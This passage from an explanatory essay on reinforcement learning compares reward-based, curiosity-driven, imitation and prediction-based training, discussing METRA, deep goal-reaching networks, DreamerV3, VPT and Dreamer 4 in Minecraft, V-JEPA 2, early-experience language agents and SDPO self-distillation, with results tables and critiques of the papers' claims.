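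S²A is 40,000 for a maze with 100 squares and four moves, and 4 million for one with 1,000 squares. The Ant, a standard simulated robot, has a state of 29 numbers, and would have 10²⁹ states if each number could take only ten values. The guarantee still holds for such a robot, but nobody could collect the experience it requires. A theorem for large worlds has to assume some structure, such as that similar states behave alike, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

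### METRA and distance in time

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, respond by abandoning complete coverage. They point out that a curious robot may keep finding new combinations of joint angles forever without leaving the spot. Skill discovery has the opposite problem, since skills that barely differ can satisfy its objective.

METRA learns a map, φ, from states to points in a small space. The agent draws a direction w in that space and earns reward for moving along it:

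r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · w

where s′ is the state after s. The map has to obey one constraint, which is that states one step apart can be at most 1 apart on the map.

METRA's total reward over an attempt depends only on where the agent started and finished. Suppose a robot waves its legs for 200 steps and can move between any two of the resulting postures within 5 steps. The map can't place those postures more than 5 apart, so the waving earns at most 5 in total. If the robot instead spends 200 steps walking to a place it can't reach any faster, it can earn up to 200. DIAYN's reward doesn't account for how many steps apart two states are. Because METRA measures distance in steps, it works as well for camera images as for numerical readings.

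Park and colleagues tested METRA in five environments. They report that it was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone. But METRA neglects movements that don't take the robot far, including the small ones it may need to thread a needle.

### Goal-reaching with up to 1,024 layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, had agents practise reaching goals, such as a position in a maze, without rewarding them for arriving. The agents learned from a matching exercise instead. A network receives a state s, an action a and several candidate states. One candidate, g, really did come later in the same attempt, and the rest come from other attempts. The network gives each candidate a score f, and training reduces

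loss = −log( e^f(s, a, g) / Σⱼ e^f(s, a, gⱼ) )

where the sum covers all the candidates. If the true future scores 2 and three decoys score 0, the network gives the true one a probability of 7.39 / 10.39, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has been set. An attempt that misses its goal still teaches the network what leads where.

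Networks in RL usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues found that this method benefits from many more. The scores are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, push (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm, push (hard) | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Arm, pick from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
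| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The largest relative gains come from tasks where the small network had hardly ever succeeded, and in the humanoid's big maze even the deep network spent only 6% of its time near the goal. But the humanoid's behaviour did change with depth, from falling over or throwing itself towards the target with 4 layers, to walking with 16, to vaulting over a maze wall with 256. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 layers only for the humanoid's mazes, and performance in the U-shaped one was still rising.

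They compared this with algorithms that do learn from a reward for being near the goal, which gained nothing from going beyond four layers. The deep matching method beat all of its rivals on eight of the ten tasks, though SAC, a standard reward-based algorithm, was competitive in two of the humanoid's mazes. This supports the information objection, since the algorithm with a richer signal could make use of a much bigger network, but it doesn't prove it, because the algorithms differ in more than how much information they receive.

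Some of the gain from depth came from better exploration. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth also mostly failed to help on fixed sets of recorded experience, and it made performance far worse in two of three such tests.

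One test measured transfer directly by letting the Ant practise only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point, then testing it on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. A 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest, apparently by joining short journeys into a long one.

### Work from 2026

Three papers from 2026 continue these lines of research. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* introduces ROVER, which again aims to cover as many states as possible, and compares it with RND and other earlier methods. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, agents practise on goals they set themselves. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* presents a method intended to learn skills from less experience.

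Li gave curiosity a harder test by never providing a task reward. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent that learned from prediction error scored 81 and one that used RND scored 62, against 9 for an agent with no reward of any kind. On Taxi, where the agent has to pick up and deliver a passenger, the two curious agents scored −1,263 and −1,283, worse than the −772 of the agent with no reward. This is presumably because many of the actions an agent can try in Taxi are mistakes.

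Li's own method rewards actions after which prediction errors shrink. It scored 243 on CartPole and delivered nearly every passenger on Taxi, which is surprisingly good for an agent that was never told to deliver them. But Li's agents could tell when an attempt had ended. A CartPole attempt ends early when the pole falls, and a Taxi attempt when the passenger arrives, so the endings may have leaked information about the task, as Laskin and colleagues found in earlier tests of skill discovery.

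### Curiosity as another reward

Defenders of reward can object that intrinsic reward is only another reward, which fairly describes how these agents choose actions. Even the agent in Jin and colleagues' proof rewards itself for reaching each state in turn. Wang and colleagues also define a reward for goal-reaching, the probability of arriving at the goal on the next step, and use their network's scores in place of that reward's long-run total.

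But the objection overlooks where the useful knowledge came from. Rajeswar and colleagues had to discard their agent's critic, which had learned from the intrinsic reward. The world model learned from observations, and the reward only influenced which observations it got. Curiosity worked worst when it was only another reward, as in the original URLB agents that learned from images. Every part that carried over in those agents had depended on the intrinsic reward, and Rajeswar and colleagues blame this dependence for the poor results.

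Silver and colleagues could accept this, since they allow an agent to learn by prediction. A harder problem for both sides is that people chose what these agents would be curious about. They decided that distance in steps matters, or that a goal is a position in a maze, and a bad choice produces an agent that watches static. Only the chosen formula directed these agents' attention, whereas infants usually have a caregiver to direct theirs.

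### One body at a time

URLB tests each agent in the same body it explored with and in almost the same world, which Rajeswar and colleagues name as a main limitation of the benchmark. Its twelve tasks are four goals for each of three bodies, and the goals overlap, since an agent that can balance has already learned part of both walking and running. Jiang and colleagues distinguish exploring within an environment from exploring across environments and argue that general intelligence needs both, but URLB measures only the first. XLand's agents, by contrast, had to cope with new landscapes and new games.

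Rajeswar and colleagues came closest to testing a new body when they altered the walker and the quadruped after exploration. They added delays and random errors to the controls and changed the length of the legs. Exploration in the normal body still helped. With mild or moderate changes, the quadruped did better after 100,000 rewarded steps than an agent trained from scratch in the altered body for a million steps. This is a good result, but the altered quadruped kept the same basic body, and the task was still walking.

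URLB's main comparison also favours exploration. By the time of the test, the curious agent has had 2.1 million steps in its body, while the untrained agent has had 100,000. A gain therefore shows only that unrewarded experience is better than no experience. Testing the missing-experience objection would require comparing unrewarded experience with the same amount of rewarded experience on a different task. For example, an agent that had spent 2 million steps learning to walk might learn to run sooner than one that had spent them exploring without reward. URLB could be used to test this because it has four tasks for each body.

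## Finding a diamond in Minecraft, by reward and by watching people

The simulated robots in URLB each had to learn a single movement. Getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes a long chain of different steps, and experienced players need about 20 minutes. Researchers have trained one agent to do it from reward alone and others by starting with recordings of people playing.

### Twelve items and one held-down button

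A Minecraft player starts with nothing, in a randomly generated world made of blocks. The route to a diamond goes like this:

1. Break a tree for logs, then turn logs into planks and planks into sticks.
2. Build a crafting table and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, build a furnace and smelt the ore into ingots.
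5. Make an iron pickaxe, dig deep underground and find a diamond.

An agent that acts at random has practically no chance of breaking its first log, because it must hold down the mouse button without a pause. Estimates of how long this takes differ. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, estimate 60 consecutive actions at 20 actions per second. An agent that pressed the button half the time would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) tries. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, assume 400 actions with 25 options each, for odds of about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

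Even if breaking blocks were easy, the length of the chain would be a problem. If an agent that has just obtained one item has a 1% chance of finding the next by chance, its probability of getting all twelve items in one game is 1 in 10²⁴. If it earns a reward for each item, it can learn to get each one reliably before it has to find the next, so it needs about 100 tries per item, or 1,200 in total.

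Rewards for each item can also mislead the agent. Baker and colleagues point out that the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready. That leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a table to make its next pickaxe.

### DreamerV3 and training in imagination

DreamerV3 is the third version of Dreamer, the agent with a world model that did well on URLB. It learned Minecraft from scratch, with no human recordings and no intrinsic reward. In each game it earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items. It also earned 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost.

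Its world model has four main parts:

- An *encoder* compresses each observation into a short code.
- A *memory* combines the previous code and action with what it already holds.
- A *predictor* guesses the next code from the memory alone, before the observation arrives.
- Several *output networks* use the memory and the code to reconstruct the observation, and to predict the reward and whether the game continues.

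Training reduces the total error

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

where L_pred is the error of the output networks. L_dyn and L_rep both measure how far the predicted code was from the real one. The first corrects the predictor, and the second corrects the encoder so that its codes become easier to predict. The encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving everything out, so the second correction has a small weight, and both stop once the mismatch is small.

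The actor network chooses actions, and the critic network estimates future reward. Both learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates. Researchers call this *training in imagination*. The model starts from a stored moment, the actor picks an action, and the model predicts the next code and reward. They repeat this for 16 steps, less than a second of play, and the critic estimates the reward that would come afterwards.

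Suppose the agent has a stone pickaxe and can see iron ore in the distance. In one imagined sequence it walks towards the ore, and in another it walks away. Neither sequence receives a reward within 16 steps, but the critic values the final position at 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the sequences are worth 0.997¹⁶ × 0.9 ≈ 0.86 and 0.997¹⁶ × 0.3 ≈ 0.29 (ignoring the critic's estimates along the way). Training therefore makes the agent more likely to walk towards the ore, even though it hasn't taken any of these steps in the real game.

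The same discount factor shows how much the agent depends on its milestone rewards. A reward 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away, so its value is multiplied by 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³². If only the diamond earned a reward, it would be worth practically nothing to an agent at the start of a game. DreamerV3 had no human data or curriculum, as Hafner and colleagues say, but it was rewarded for the milestones leading to a diamond.

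All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while three other algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, according to the project page by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The full 100 million steps take about 58 days at 20 steps per second, although the published paper gives 100 days. Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days, with the same settings as DreamerV3 used on more than 150 other tasks.

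Finding a diamond once doesn't show that an agent can do it reliably. An earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agents were obtaining diamonds in only 0.4% of games by the end of training. Their average return was 9.1, so a typical game stopped around the iron steps. IMPALA, the best of the other algorithms, averaged 7.1, and PPO averaged 5.1.

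### Does the world model learn from reward or from prediction?

DreamerV3's world model learns from predicting rewards and future returns, which gives it a task-specific signal, and from reconstructing observations, a signal that doesn't depend on the task. Hafner and colleagues tested the importance of each signal by removing it (an experiment called an *ablation*) on 14 varied tasks.

Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of DreamerV3. One stopped errors about reward and return from changing the model's internal representations, and the other stopped reconstruction errors from changing them. The actor still learned to maximise reward in both. They found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and that reward signals improved it further on only some of the tasks.

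The information objection would predict this. Each image in Minecraft has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and a game can last 36,000 steps, but the milestones provide at most twelve rewards per game. An agent that had to learn what trees and furnaces look like from those rewards alone would have very little information.

The result is consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which allows for learning by prediction, but it counts against reward-only training as the better way to learn about the world. But the test wasn't quite fair to reward-only training, because it removed reconstruction from an agent designed around it. MuZero learns its model mainly by predicting rewards and returns, and never reconstructs an image. Hafner and colleagues report that its median score on 57 Atari games was 693% of a human player's, compared with 830% for DreamerV3. An agent can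 evidently learn a useful model from reward too, though MuZero used far more computing power than DreamerV3.

Predicting pixels may not be what makes the prediction signal useful. A model that reconstructs images has to learn details that look striking but don't matter. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes Dreamer-CDP, which predicts its own next internal state instead of the next image. Dreamer-CDP matched the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a simpler game inspired by Minecraft, where earlier methods without reconstruction had fallen short.

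### Learning to play from online videos

People have uploaded a huge amount of Minecraft video to the internet, and it contains information about how to get diamonds. But an agent needs to know which keys to press, and the videos don't record that. OpenAI's VPT (Baker et al.) solves this by training a second network to predict the key presses from the video.

A policy has to predict an action aₜ from the frames up to that moment. An *inverse-dynamics model* also sees what happened next:

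policy: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse-dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

where o₁ to o_T are all the frames of a clip. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed E. To predict the same keypress in advance, a policy would have to guess what the player wanted.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They trained an inverse-dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer players' actions from video, and it identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy in recordings it hadn't seen. In a later test, training on only 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000, gave nearly the same results. The team collected about 270,000 hours of online video, discarded clips with problems such as a player's face in the corner, and used the model to label the actions in the remaining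 70,000 hours. They then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

By imitating people, the policy learned to chop trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally build a crafting table, but it rarely combined these skills. It built 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players built 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then trained agents with RL to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, within ten minutes. The agents earned reward for fifteen kinds of item, with more for the later ones. The researchers compared three starting points:

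| Starting point | Final reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | almost 0 | Found a few sticks, never collected logs reliably |
| Policy trained on all the videos | about 13 | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but couldn't smelt |
| The same policy, after more training on the first minutes of games | 25 | Made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games and got diamonds in almost 20% |

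The last agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games. Human players with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, got diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

This is unusually clear evidence for the missing-experience objection, because the agents played the same game for the same reward. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Without the videos, RL had almost no successes to reinforce. Language models have the same problem with questions they never answer correctly.

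Reward was also necessary. The policies that only imitated never made an iron pickaxe, although players in the videos must have made thousands. The experience that helped came from people pursuing goals, unlike that of a robot exploring out of curiosity. A video gives an agent some of what it might get from watching an expert live, but the agent can't try things out in the same world at the same time.

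Another experiment resembles latent learning, because the agent had learned skills from the videos before they were of any use. RL normally changes a policy to suit whatever earns reward now, so an agent learning to chop trees can forget how to use a furnace before it ever has any iron. Baker and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for drifting from the original policy, much like the one in GRPO. The penalty's weight starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05% after each round of training, so the agent is eventually free to change. Without the penalty, training on reward alone destroyed the unused skills, and the agent only ever learned to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already get.

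### Dreamer 4 and practice without the game

VPT's agents needed about 1.4 million games of practice, or more than twenty years of play. A robot can't practise that much, especially if its early mistakes might break something. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore gave their next agent, Dreamer 4, a harder version of the problem. It had to learn from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's gameplay recordings how to get diamonds, without playing the game until the final test.

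Training had three stages. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model by predicting the recorded video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. The recordings include an event log, so the researchers could tell when a player had completed each task. In the last stage, Dreamer 4 practised with RL inside its world model, with a penalty for straying far from what people do.

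To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person used a mouse and keyboard to try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and inventory items sometimes turn into something else.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of an hour each. The first three columns are for agents that only imitated people. The first started from a random network, the second from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, and the third from Dreamer 4's world model. These are the percentages of games in which each agent obtained the item:

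| Item | Random start | Gemma 3 | World model | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
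| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Learning to predict video raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practising for reward inside the world model raised it to 29.0%. The first gain slightly overstates the benefit of prediction, because the world model trained on all of the recordings, while the randomly initialized agent trained only on the relevant parts. Reward helped most at the end of the chain, where imitation was weakest. Practice also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe, when the agent succeeded, from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

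The diamond result is historic, but the success rate was only 0.7%, or seven games in a thousand. Dreamer 4 also had help. During the test, a script of 25 instructions set its next task, from mining logs to mining diamonds. When Hafner and colleagues trained the imitating agent with the world model to play without task instructions, its success rate for iron pickaxes was 0.1% instead of 16.9%. So the order of the steps, which people supplied, mattered at least as much as either prediction or reward. The researchers list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

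Dreamer 4's other main result concerns how much labelled data a world model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but revealed the players' actions for only some of them. They then measured how accurately each model predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model that had seen no actions to 100% for one that had seen them all:

| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
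|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

Most of what the model learned therefore came from watching. It also applied what it learned about actions to new regions. In one test, its training video had action labels only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans, and none for two regions with different blocks and creatures. In those two regions it still reached 76% on the first measure and 80% on the second. These figures are for predicting video, though. The agent that found diamonds was trained with actions labelled for every hour of video, so nobody has yet shown that 100 labelled hours are enough to find diamonds.

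### Why the success rates aren't comparable

| Agent | Recorded play | Reward | Practice in the game | Length of a game | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | none | 1 point for each of 12 items | about 1,400 hours | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| VPT, imitation only | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 labelled hours | none | none | 60 minutes | 0% |
| VPT with RL | the same | weighted points for 15 items | about 194,000 hours | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
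| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 labelled hours | success at 20 tasks, from event logs | none | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

VPT with RL appears to be far ahead, but it also had by far the most practice. DreamerV3 had the easiest version of the game. Its blocks broke within a few steps, it crafted an item with a single action, and it received a list of everything it was carrying. VPT and Dreamer 4 received only the screen image, and they had to hold the button down for the full time to break a block and drag items around a crafting screen with the mouse. However, DreamerV3's game ended when it died, whereas VPT's agents came back to life without their items and carried on.

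Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. They are counting all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected, but VPT trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio of training data is closer to 28.

The comparisons within each project are much more informative than the comparisons between them. VPT's random network failed in a game where it had to hold the mouse button down, while DreamerV3 succeeded in one where it didn't. The videos taught VPT, in part, how people use a mouse, and a small change to the controls can replace some of that knowledge. VPT's result therefore doesn't show that an agent must watch people to learn the rest of the chain.

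### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

All of these agents learned and played in Minecraft, but *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that applies the idea to real robots. It first learned from more than 1 million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. Like Dreamer-CDP, it predicts an abstract description of those parts instead of their pixels.

The researchers then trained the model on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, so that it could predict the results of an arm's movements. To use it, they provide a picture of the result they want, such as a cup in a new place, and a planner searches for movements whose predicted outcome is close to that picture. This worked for picking up and placing objects with arms in two laboratories, without any training data from those arms. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the model also needed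 no reward or training on the particular task.

This is better evidence of transfer than a new Minecraft world, because the cameras, rooms and objects were real and new to the model. But moving an object takes seconds, and a person still has to supply the goal as a picture. The demonstration also doesn't show how much the million hours of general video contributed and how much the 62 hours with robots did. Dreamer 4's world model can simulate a robot arm after training on robot recordings, and people have steered the simulated arm to lift a bowl and move a towel, but Hafner and colleagues haven't used the model to control a real arm.

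## Language agents that learn from consequences and comments instead of scores

A policy that imitates recordings, as VPT did before its RL stage, learns what people did but not what would have happened if they had done something else. It often can't recover from its first mistake, because the people it copies rarely made that mistake and so rarely showed how to correct it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this in language-model agents that do tasks such as shopping on a website. Before receiving any reward, the agent tries its own actions at points along an expert's route and learns from what happens next.

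The reasons for leaving out reward were practical. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in each box correctly, and reward in long tasks is often sparse.

### Two ways to use the result of an action

The method starts with demonstrations, which are lists of situations, each paired with the action an expert took. In each situation the agent proposes several alternative actions, and the researchers carry them out and record the results. In a flight-booking task, for example, one alternative might be to enter an invalid date, which would produce an error message. We write s for the situation, a for the alternative and s′ for the text describing the result.

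In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the result by reducing

loss = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

The same network then learns to imitate the expert. Unlike Dreamer, which plans or practises inside its world model, this method has no separate simulator. The hope is that a network able to predict error messages will be less likely to cause them.

In *self-reflection*, the model reads what the expert's action and the alternatives led to, and writes an explanation, c, of why the expert's action was better. Training then makes the explanation and the expert's action, a\*, more likely together:

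loss = −Σ log p(c, a\* | s)

Suppose a shopper has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the agent's alternative is a $30 red one. One reason in the explanation would be that the red shirt is over budget, and a habit of checking the price should help with other purchases too.

The prompt names the expert's action and asks the model to justify it, so the model doesn't decide which action was better. This can lead the model to invent reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants blue wireless headphones for under $130. The model's explanation for passing over a blue pair with decorative ears is that they "may not be the desired style", although the shopper hadn't mentioned ears.

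### Gains over imitation

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models in eight environments. These are the percentages of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed, except that SearchQA measures how closely its answers match the correct ones:

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | Prediction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
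| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing a search engine) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment with every model. For this model, the average gain was about 5 points from prediction and 7 from reflection. Reflection helped most with travel planning, where an itinerary has to meet many constraints at once.

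Two comparisons suggest that seeing the results matters. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its success in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Another method used the same alternatives but only taught the model to prefer the expert's action. It reached 53.1% before its training collapsed, a gain about half as large as the one from prediction. So part of the benefit may come from learning which actions the expert avoided, and the rest from learning what those actions lead to.

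Zhang and colleagues report that they gave each method as many training updates as imitation, but their ALFWorld figures don't seem to match. At 16 examples per update, one pass through the 189,279 recorded results takes about 11,800 updates, while the two passes through the expert's 21,031 actions take about 2,600. Some of the gain on ALFWorld may therefore come from extra training.

The researchers also tested unfamiliar tasks in three of the environments. In ALFWorld, the score of Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation fell from 80.5% to 63.3% on these tasks, while the model trained on prediction scored 78.1%. The unfamiliar BFCLv3 tasks removed a tool, omitted a detail or added a lot of irrelevant data. Imitation scored 6.7% on them and the new methods scored 7.6% and 8.0%, so nearly every attempt failed. On SearchQA, the new methods gained 2 to 3 points over imitation. The paper's tables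 show higher scores on the unfamiliar SearchQA questions than on the familiar ones, perhaps because they were easier, although its text says that unfamiliar tasks lowered scores in every environment.

This is reasonable evidence of transfer within an environment. It does not show whether learning to predict a shop's web pages helps with household chores, and Xi and colleagues found that reward training was weak at transfer between environments.

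### Adding reward afterwards

Zhang and colleagues then trained the agents with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows success rates before and after this stage:

| Starting point | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0 → 83.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 64.8 |
| Imitation | 80.5 → 93.8 | 47.3 → 80.5 | 51.6 → 84.4 |
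| Prediction | 85.9 → 97.7 | 58.6 → 91.4 | 56.2 → 91.4 |
| Reflection | 85.2 → 98.5 | 58.2 → 89.8 | 62.2 → 89.8 |

In ALFWorld, training on reward without demonstrations did slightly better than training on demonstrations without reward. But in WebShop, the Llama model never succeeded before training, and RL barely improved it. Qwen succeeded less than 1% of the time before training, which was apparently enough for RL to raise its success rate to 64.8%. Whether reward-only training of a pretrained model works well or fails can evidently depend on a few early successes.

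After the same fixed amount of RL, agents first trained with early experience scored 4 to 11 points higher than agents first trained by imitation. This doesn't establish the higher ceiling the paper claims, because the imitation-trained agents might have caught up with more RL.

Agents can also learn from prediction and reward together. *ECHO*, by Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, trains agents that type commands into a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. It rewards the agents and also trains them to predict the computer's output, so they can learn how the computer behaves even from failed attempts.

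### A failed score and an error message

Sometimes an environment also returns a comment in words. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents SDPO, a method that uses such comments to turn a model into its own teacher.

Suppose a model has to write a program that averages a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty. It writes 16 answers, and all of them divide the total by the number of items without checking for an empty list. Every answer fails and gets a score of 0, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. But the computer has also returned the message "division by zero" and the input that caused it, an empty list. SDPO uses this in four steps:

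1. The model writes an answer without any feedback.
2. The computer runs it and returns the error message.
3. The same model rereads its answer with the message added to its prompt. It writes nothing new, and only works out how probable each possible token now is at each point.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the message towards its probabilities with it.

The model with the message is the teacher and the model without it is the student. This is *self-distillation*, and it is *on-policy* because the model learns from text it wrote itself. The advantage of a token is

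A = log( p(token | question, feedback, text so far) / p(token | question, text so far) )

Suppose that after the program's opening line the student gives "return" a probability of 0.9 and "if", which could begin a check for an empty list, 0.05. With the error message, these become 0.2 and 0.7. The advantage of "return" is then log(0.2/0.9) = −1.5, and that of "if" is log(0.7/0.05) = 2.6. The opening line was fine, so the error message barely changes the probabilities of its tokens, and their advantages are about 0. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas this method mainly corrects the tokens where the mistake occurs.

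On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers.

SDPO can also work without comments, by showing the teacher one of the model's own successful answers to the same question. On four sciences and a test of software tools, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. But chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of that difference, mostly because one model scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, SDPO scored lower than GRPO with both models.

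Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When trained with SDPO on a single problem, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as with repeated sampling. An error message, unlike a score of 0, is informative from the first failure. SDPO therefore answers the information objection directly, by giving the agent more than a reward.

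*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method in which the model reads a comment on its first answer, writes a second answer, and then learns to give that second answer on the first try.

### When the teacher knows the answer

A self-teacher is no more capable than its student, so its only advantage is what it has read. That becomes a problem if the feedback includes the solution. Suppose the answer to a mathematics question is 400. A teacher that has seen the number can favour whatever leads to 400, for reasons the student can't see. The student can match it only by memorising that this question goes with 400. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this *leakage*, and reports that SDPO's performance peaks early and then gradually declines. The student learns mostly from useful corrections at first, but as it catches up with the teacher, it mostly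 learns memorised links.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this kind of training and find that its dominant failure is a gradual loss of variety in how the model reasons. Yue and colleagues measured a similar loss in models trained on scores. Robert and Qader agree that the problem isn't specific to self-distillation but think inside information makes it worse.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) is the harshest assessment. It found that SDPO's gains on LiveCodeBench v6 were confined to problems the model had seen in training, and that gains in other subjects came with worse performance on unfamiliar tasks. If this is right, the 7.6-point lead over GRPO shows better mastery of practised problems and is little evidence of better programming in general. The paper also compared the training signal of a related method for mathematics with the signal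 that would have helped on held-out problems. The two matched equally poorly whether the teacher saw the correct solution, a shuffled one or none, so the solution seemed to contribute almost nothing.

Comments may also be redundant when the score is informative. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on writing fast code for graphics processors, where the score rises gradually as the code improves. SDPO averaged 26.3% with comments and 30.4% without them. Results varied a lot between the three runs, but SDPO did better without comments in each.

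Newer methods therefore combine the two signals. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses reward to train on correct answers and feedback to train on failed ones. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the informed teacher for a question only while the model fails every attempt at it, then switches to reward. This division seems sensible because comments are most valuable when every score is zero, and reward is the safer target once some attempts succeed.

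### Induction Labs' terminal model

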